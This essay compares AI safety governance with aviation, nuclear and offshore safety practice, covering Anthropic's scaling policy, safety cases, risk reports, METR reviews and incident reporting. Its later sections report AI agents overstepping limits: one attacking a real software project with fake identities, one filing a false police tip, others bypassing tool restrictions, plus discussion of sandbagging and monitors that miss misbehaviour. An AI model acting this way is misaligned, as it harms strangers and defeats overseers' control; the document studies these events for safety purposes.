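thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance. In a companion post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

The main defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen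 times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Another participant argued that the original plan depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

The wording of the older policies mostly supports the critics. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, and readers at the time had good reason to take this as a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund found that the original exception for competitors covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

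The defenders have a better case that Anthropic was right to replace the old text. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections and will now publish regular reports on its overall risk. They also warn that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

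The dispute is possible because one company writes, interprets and revises the scale. If a level 3 valve is too expensive, a chemical company cannot change IEC 61508, although it may be tempted to adjust the estimates that go into the calculation.

Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the aim was a "higher standard of safety" and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei also called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models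 that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would restore the structure of the 2023 policy and allow a government to enforce it.

### What "level" means on each ladder

A safety integrity level is based mainly on a calculation, a biosafety level on known properties of the organism, and an AI Safety Level on the company's judgement. The difference matters most when people disagree. Engineers who disagree about whether a valve needs level 1 or level 2 can compare their figures for leaks and tolerable risk. Biologists can look up how a virus spreads and whether a vaccine works. If Anthropic's experts disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, tests may not settle the question, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

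The basis of a level also affects what outsiders can learn from its number. Level 2 in IEC 61508 covers the same range of failure rates in a brewery and a refinery, so a buyer can compare two valves. Biosafety level 3 means broadly the same precautions in any US laboratory. ASL-3 means the protections that Anthropic currently maintains, whose details may change as long as they remain at least as strong. Another developer could claim "level 3" protection without having comparable safeguards. Since there is no defined level 4, outsiders can also learn little from the 3 about how much protection a more dangerous model would need.

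A developer could restore part of the engineers' calculation by stating how often its safeguards are allowed to fail. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly limit on a given attack, the controls had to stop about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten falls just short of level 1 in IEC 61508. The comparison is rough because attackers adapt to safeguards, unlike a hazard such as a burst hose. A published target would still give testers something definite to check, which a label such as "level 3" does not provide on its own.

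## Safety cases for AI systems

Even if every safeguard meets its target, someone still has to judge whether the whole plant, aircraft or AI model is safe enough to use. Several industries base that judgement on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operator writes the case, and a regulator or another outsider decides whether it is convincing.

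### From reactors to oil platforms

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The offshore oil industry adopted them later, after a disaster.

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

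Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, reported in 1990 that a government inspection shortly before the accident had been too superficial to test the platform's safety. He wanted each operator to show how it controlled its own major hazards, instead of leaving inspectors to check platforms against lists of detailed rules. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, a company could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, had accepted the platform's safety case.

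Safety cases suit industries where no two sites are alike, because the law sets the goal and the operator explains how it will meet it. They rely heavily on a reviewer who can recognise a bad explanation.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay beside the wing and touched a pipe carrying very hot air.

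The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this assumption. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose how much work was unfinished when it presented the results. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

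Thirty years of flying is good evidence about common faults, but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of a leak and a hot pipe, which might not occur for decades. A team looking for ways the aircraft could catch fire would have had a reason to inspect the bay containing the pipe. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review warned of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

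### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that could be false, evidence is data or a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw the parts as a tree. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, one such tree format.

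Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a language model will not enable amateur criminals to break into a power company.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs cannot succeed without help writing the attack code | Police records of past attacks | They can buy the code |
| 2. The test tasks are no harder than writing that code | Comparison by security experts | The tests demand skills that a real attack does not |
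| 3. The model fails the tasks | No successes in 200 attempts | There were too few attempts |
| **4. The failures show the limit of the model's ability (most likely to fail)** | **Trials with better tools and extra training** | **The model recognises the test and holds back, or the testers get less out of it than criminals would** |
| 5. The model's abilities will not grow before the next review | Repeat tests every three months | Someone builds a better tool for it next week |

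The argument is that amateurs need the code, the model cannot write it, and this will remain true until the next review. Every claim in the argument has to hold.

If the attempts are independent, 200 failures give 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 1.5% of the time under those test conditions. But a model that was deliberately underperforming would also fail all 200, so running more attempts would not help with the fourth claim. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible, because a model could underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Testers can retrain the model on similar tasks and reward success, which should bring out a hidden skill, although a sufficiently capable model might resist the retraining.

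The second claim is easier to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence from tests, with no argument in between. A reader cannot tell why failing those tests should mean that the system is harmless. Anthropic made a similar point in November 2026, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*; "eval" is short for evaluation).

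### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Two papers brought the method to frontier AI. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which sorts the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
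- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one despite the safeguards, but it would not try.
- **Deference:** a trustworthy AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

They expected developers to use arguments further down this list as models became more capable. The invented example above is an inability argument, which is the simplest kind and the first to stop holding as capabilities grow.

In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They described a safety case as having objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and thought both companies and regulators could use one. They also discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could do much to inform decisions.

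The idea spread quickly. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and has since published several sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks. The first *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda, relied on the two papers to define the term.

Buhl and colleagues took their definition of a safety case almost unchanged from a 2007 British defence standard. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases leave out much of the method used in safety-critical industries.

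### A case written at the end

In older industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues found that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable danger and argues that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where manufacturers test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. An equivalent safety case for a language model would cover design choices, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, and would record who considered the risks of a new architecture before anyone built it.

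They also question the reason for using safety cases at all. Both founding papers justify the method partly by its use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries, which assumes that techniques from those industries carry over to AI. If none do, the method's record there is no reason to expect AI safety cases to work, and developers should call the practice something else.

This is a good argument against relying on the reputation of safety cases in other industries, but it does not show that AI safety cases are useless. A safety argument about an AI model can be sound regardless of what engineers did on oil platforms. The effect of safety cases on offshore safety is also hard to isolate, because the industry adopted Cullen's other recommendations at about the same time.

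AI safety cases rely heavily on late testing, which is understandable because a developer cannot predict a model's behaviour from its training data and has to test the result. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can calculate from a blade's shape and material roughly what a bird will do to it. Even if AI is too new for the full method, developers should still record what they did to reduce a danger during training. Feakins and colleagues think that record-keeping, hazard logs and clear arguments suit any technology.

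Another reply is that some of the work already covers development. Clymer and colleagues said that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system, and researchers at the AI Security Institute proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the coverage thin, and they object that separate cases hide how one stage affects the next. But their list of 13 documents ends in 2025, so it leaves out the most developed examples.

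Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on monitoring during training, including checks on the training tasks and data. This is closer to what the critics want, although the report still describes a model that Anthropic had already built.

The critics' own example shows how hard it is to make a safety case for an AI system. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, they list two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping people make weapons, along with controls during development, deployment and later use. The evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, so the example shows how to lay out an argument but not that a developer could complete one.

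They also note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that ALARP, the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, eases the problem. ALARP does not help if the harm counts as infinite, because then no safeguard could cost too much. Someone still has to set a finite value on the harm or a limit on its likelihood.

### Arguing for safety or estimating risk

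Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, objected to safety cases for a different reason in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argued that writing them distorts how people reason, because someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away problems. Instead, he wanted companies to publish reports on how much risk their models pose.

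Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of the old complaint about paper safety, and reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of the objection, because the Nimrod team had decades of evidence and interpreted it in light of a conclusion they had already reached. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, made a similar criticism of safety cases in 2011 and wanted analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

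Unlike a safety case, a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate a low risk in either document.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy once required a document much like a safety case. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but it published a report on sabotage risk anyway because, it said, ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Since version 3.0 of the policy, it has published periodic risk reports that cover all its deployed models.

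*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. A separate team at Anthropic reviewed the report, as did METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends, is built much like a safety case. It divides the risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

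risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards do not prevent.

Eight claims then support the conclusion that the total is low. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through them one by one.

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | thezvi's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Probably true for now, but tests could miss them |
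| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable if only catastrophes count |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about some of the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | Probably true, but weakly argued |
| 5. Safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from known or situational misalignment | Sceptical |
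| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown, widespread misalignment | Disagrees, because nobody would have detected it |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Disagrees |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | This alone keeps the total from being "very low" |

The claims are not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that if the first is false, many of the others fail too, just as one flood could disable both the generator and the pump in the reactor example. The first claim is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what a model can hide. The objection thezvi raises to the seventh claim resembles the old complaint about lists of scenarios. Showing that eight known routes to disaster are unlikely is weak evidence that a ninth is unlikely, especially when the company designed its defences with those eight in mind.

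The report differs importantly from the Nimrod case in that Anthropic published evidence against itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one disclosure, that for eleven months conversations with the company's contractors had bypassed the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. An argument that relied on the filters would have been false for all of that traffic, however well the filters performed in tests. Anthropic also judged the risk less favourably than it had in February. thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because this one revealed so much.

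It also covered a model, called only "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model. The company intended to use Model 2 only internally, so a safety case for release would not have included it. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) concluded in June that periodic assessments of a whole company were more promising than checks on one model at its release.

### METR's verdict in October

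On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its assessment of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment efforts. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

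In the terms used by Clymer and colleagues, METR accepted an inability argument and was much less persuaded by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. METR's conclusion will therefore weaken with each more capable model, even if nothing else about the company changes. Anthropic would need to collect stronger evidence about its safeguards before the inability argument fails.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after the date its findings describe.

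### What an independent reviewer needs to see

The two review teams had very different access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November team also had extensive unpublished data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the data included test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers.

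A reviewer first needs the full text, because omissions can change the verdict. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR every redacted passage and asked whether each redaction was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In October, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

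Reviewers also need the underlying evidence, because a summary can unintentionally misdescribe a test. Three days after publishing its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic issued a corrected version clarifying that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Someone with the test records could have caught the difference before publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models and their raw reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents working inside the four companies.

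Records of failures are especially valuable, and collecting them for an outsider can reveal more failures. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic staff, while assembling material for METR, discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

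A reviewer must also be free to publish an unwelcome answer. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. For the November review, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. He may be right, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement because it cannot examine the redacted evidence.

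In October, Anthropic began giving six staff from the third-party evaluator METR nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and the company has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

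In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

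The concern about ties is reasonable, but METR has criticized some of what it was shown. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then issued a second version of its review in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions.

The objection about authority is stronger. A bank's supervisor can impose penalties, and an offshore operator cannot run a platform if the regulator rejects its safety case. If METR had found in October that the risk was high, Anthropic could have kept using the models while it decided whether to let METR publish.

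## Incidents and near misses in aviation and AI

A safety case includes predictions about how a system will behave, and an incident can show that those predictions were wrong. Airliners crash too rarely for the industry to learn enough from crashes alone, so it also studies events that nearly became crashes. AI companies and testers published accounts of several such events in 2026, but few rules specify which ones they must report or who should investigate them.

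### How aviation sorts and investigates events

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. It is a serious incident if an accident was highly probable, for example when two airliners pass within metres of each other. A hazard report describes a condition that could contribute to such events, such as a confusing chart, and people can file one before anything has happened.

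The country where an aviation accident happens must investigate it, and must also investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent a repeat. Courts and regulators may still punish people, but in separate proceedings. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates. Lawyers cannot use NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet.

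Confidential reporting in the US grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

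The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 led the FAA and NASA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. Soon after the crash, the FAA also responded by requiring airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

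Reports and investigations achieve little if the regulator does not act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had already come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* reports that a National Academies review faulted the FAA and the Army for not dealing with these recurring risks. The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the collision. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, the Board has judged the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 of them "unacceptable".

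### Peer review in nuclear power

US nuclear companies chose a different model after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had a shared interest in doing so because public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, although only one company's reactor had melted.

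INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They compare the plant with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law, and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

This pressure does not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but had no power to close it. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

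### AI incidents and AI hazards

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

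The OECD's terms differ from aviation's, where an incident is an event that falls short of an accident. The OECD's use of "hazard" also differs from the engineering sense of a source of harm, because it includes events that have already happened.

| Situation | Nearest aviation term | OECD term | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can write attack code, but nobody has misused it | Hazard | AI hazard, if misuse is plausible | Hazard |
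| An agent sends malicious code to a real project, which rejects it | Serious incident | AI hazard | Event without harm |
| The project accepts the code, and a hospital's computers fail | Accident | AI incident | Event with harm |

The OECD therefore puts near misses and unused capabilities in the same category. This is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from near misses because, of the two, only near misses provide evidence about which controls worked and which did not.

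### What the law requires companies to report

Both the European Union and California require developers of the most capable models to report certain events.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
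| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

The EU's list is broader than California's because it covers breaches of rights and serious property damage well short of a catastrophe. However, only California's list has a category that clearly requires no injury or damage. Under that category, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

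Most near misses fall outside both laws. If a model tries to plant malicious code and a stranger stops it, neither law clearly requires a report, whereas the equivalent event in aviation would trigger an investigation.

### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that opened to the public in 2020, collects reports of AI harms, mostly from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can search both for ways similar tools have failed. A single case shows that a type of failure is possible, and repeated cases suggest what to test for.

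AI incident databases cannot show how common a failure is or whether AI is becoming safer, because they record only what someone noticed and published, and nobody knows how much the systems were used. Even when accidents are well recorded, counts and rates can change by different amounts. US civil aviation had 1,507 accidents in 2010 and 1,201 in 2024, a fall of 20%. But people flew more in 2024, so the accident rate fell by about a third, from 6.6 to 4.5 per 100,000 flight hours. Daleo gives these figures in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* and notes that they leave out close calls. The FAA separately counts runway incursions, one kind of close call, and divides the total by the number of take-offs and landings.

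NASA's confidential reports have the same weakness as the AI databases, since nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report. Aviation can tolerate this because it has other sources for calculating rates. For AI agents, a useful denominator for incident rates might be the number of tasks they perform with access to the live internet. Companies could count these tasks, but the count of incidents would still depend on how thoroughly people search, as Anthropic learned when its first search missed a case of unauthorised access.

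### A cyber test and a police tip

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The report counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

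AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. AISI said such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, that training was the main control on how the agents used the internet. It failed in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

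In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed different events, which the company had found while testing or using its models internally. The models had submitted real forms, run commands on an outside server, reached restricted data and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

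One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. It told the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to homicide investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

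The report's terms apply to these events as follows.

| Term | AISI's July test | False police tip | Other October cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A skilled hacking agent with internet access and a tendency to ignore limits | An agent that performs invented tasks on live webpages | Agents that persist when they cannot finish a task as given |
| Event | The agent attacks a real software project | The agent submits a made-up witness statement | An agent gets into a server or reaches paid data without paying |
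| Failed control | Alignment training | Instructions that ruled out logins and purchases but not forms | Limits on websites and on the agents' tools |
| Control that worked | The maintainer's review | The spam filter | None, in the cases that succeeded |
| Missing indicator | Live count of actions outside the exercise | Number of forms sent to real websites | Number of attempts to get around a restriction |
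| Harm | None found, though strangers had to deal with the deception | None found, beyond police time | "Minimal", according to Anthropic |

### Where the labels are disputed

People disagree most about what the hazard was in the July test. It may have been the test's set-up, which AISI can fix by restricting internet access, or the model's tendency to pursue a task even when doing so harms strangers, which customers who give the model similar access will also face. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers this test and the company's earlier incidents, attributes them to both weak operational security and the models' conduct.

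Replays of the test support blaming both the model and the set-up. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from a point shortly before the attack, and Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The set-up was similar for all four models, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access.

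The event has no agreed name either. AISI (2026) calls it "a serious incident", which fits ICAO's use of the term, since AISI thought that only human vigilance had stopped some of the attempts. The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" for an event that has already caused harm, and AISI found no harm. Under the OECD's definitions, the attack was probably a hazard, unless deceiving the maintainer counts as harm in itself.

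The dispute over the police tip is about harm and intent. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police objected to an AI system presenting invented information as though it came from a witness, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both descriptions can be true, because an investigator who reads a false tip loses the same time whatever produced it. Intent therefore matters for choosing the fix but not for judging the harm. For Anthropic, it was also luck that the police filter worked, because the company did not know the tip existed.

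Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal is plausible for the October cases taken together. However, accessing paid data without paying causes the seller a small loss, so some of these cases fit the OECD's definition of an incident better than the attack on the software project does. A system that ranks events only by the harm they caused would wrongly place those cases above the attack, which could have done far more damage.

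It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have caught the July attack. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But in one of Anthropic's own incidents, its monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made the model's actions look justified. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) cites that case as a warning about monitors that rely on what a model writes.

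### Investigating an agent

AI investigators can come close to repeating an incident with one detail changed, which crash investigators cannot do. Järviniemi and colleagues, at AISI, cut off the record of the July attack just before the agent submitted its code. They edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

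With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the team compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. A developer who tested only what these models say about right and wrong would have missed the problem.

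A model may recognise a simulated replay as a simulation, a weakness that cockpit recordings don't have. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Until that is settled, a lower attack rate is weak evidence that the hazard has shrunk.

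AISI has also built a standard test with 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident, much as aviation authorities check other aircraft for a fault found in one. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Unlike an aviation authority, AISI cannot keep a model out of service until the developer fixes the fault.

Investigators also depend on AI companies for access. For its earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and let it interview staff, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. This is generous by the standards of the AI industry, but the NTSB does not need an airline's consent to continue an investigation.

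A shared reporting system might already have found a pattern in these events. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that many of the October cases also began with unclear or impossible tasks. Such tasks cannot be the whole cause, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. But the tasks are easy to fix, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to state its limits as instructions. It has also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built safeguards that blocked every reported case when it tested them. Safeguards should at least block known cases, but the next agent may find a different route.

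### Proposals for an aviation or nuclear model

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says ICAO's blame-free investigations are especially relevant. Alan Tan, who studies aviation law at the National University of Singapore, notes that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how far to prioritise AI safety. He thinks an international agency would fail without the US and China.

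Tan's objection is strong against global certification, which would require governments to agree on how safe a model must be, but weaker against sharing reports of near misses. Airlines could agree that a mountain was in a plane's path even when they disagreed about the cost of a new warning device.

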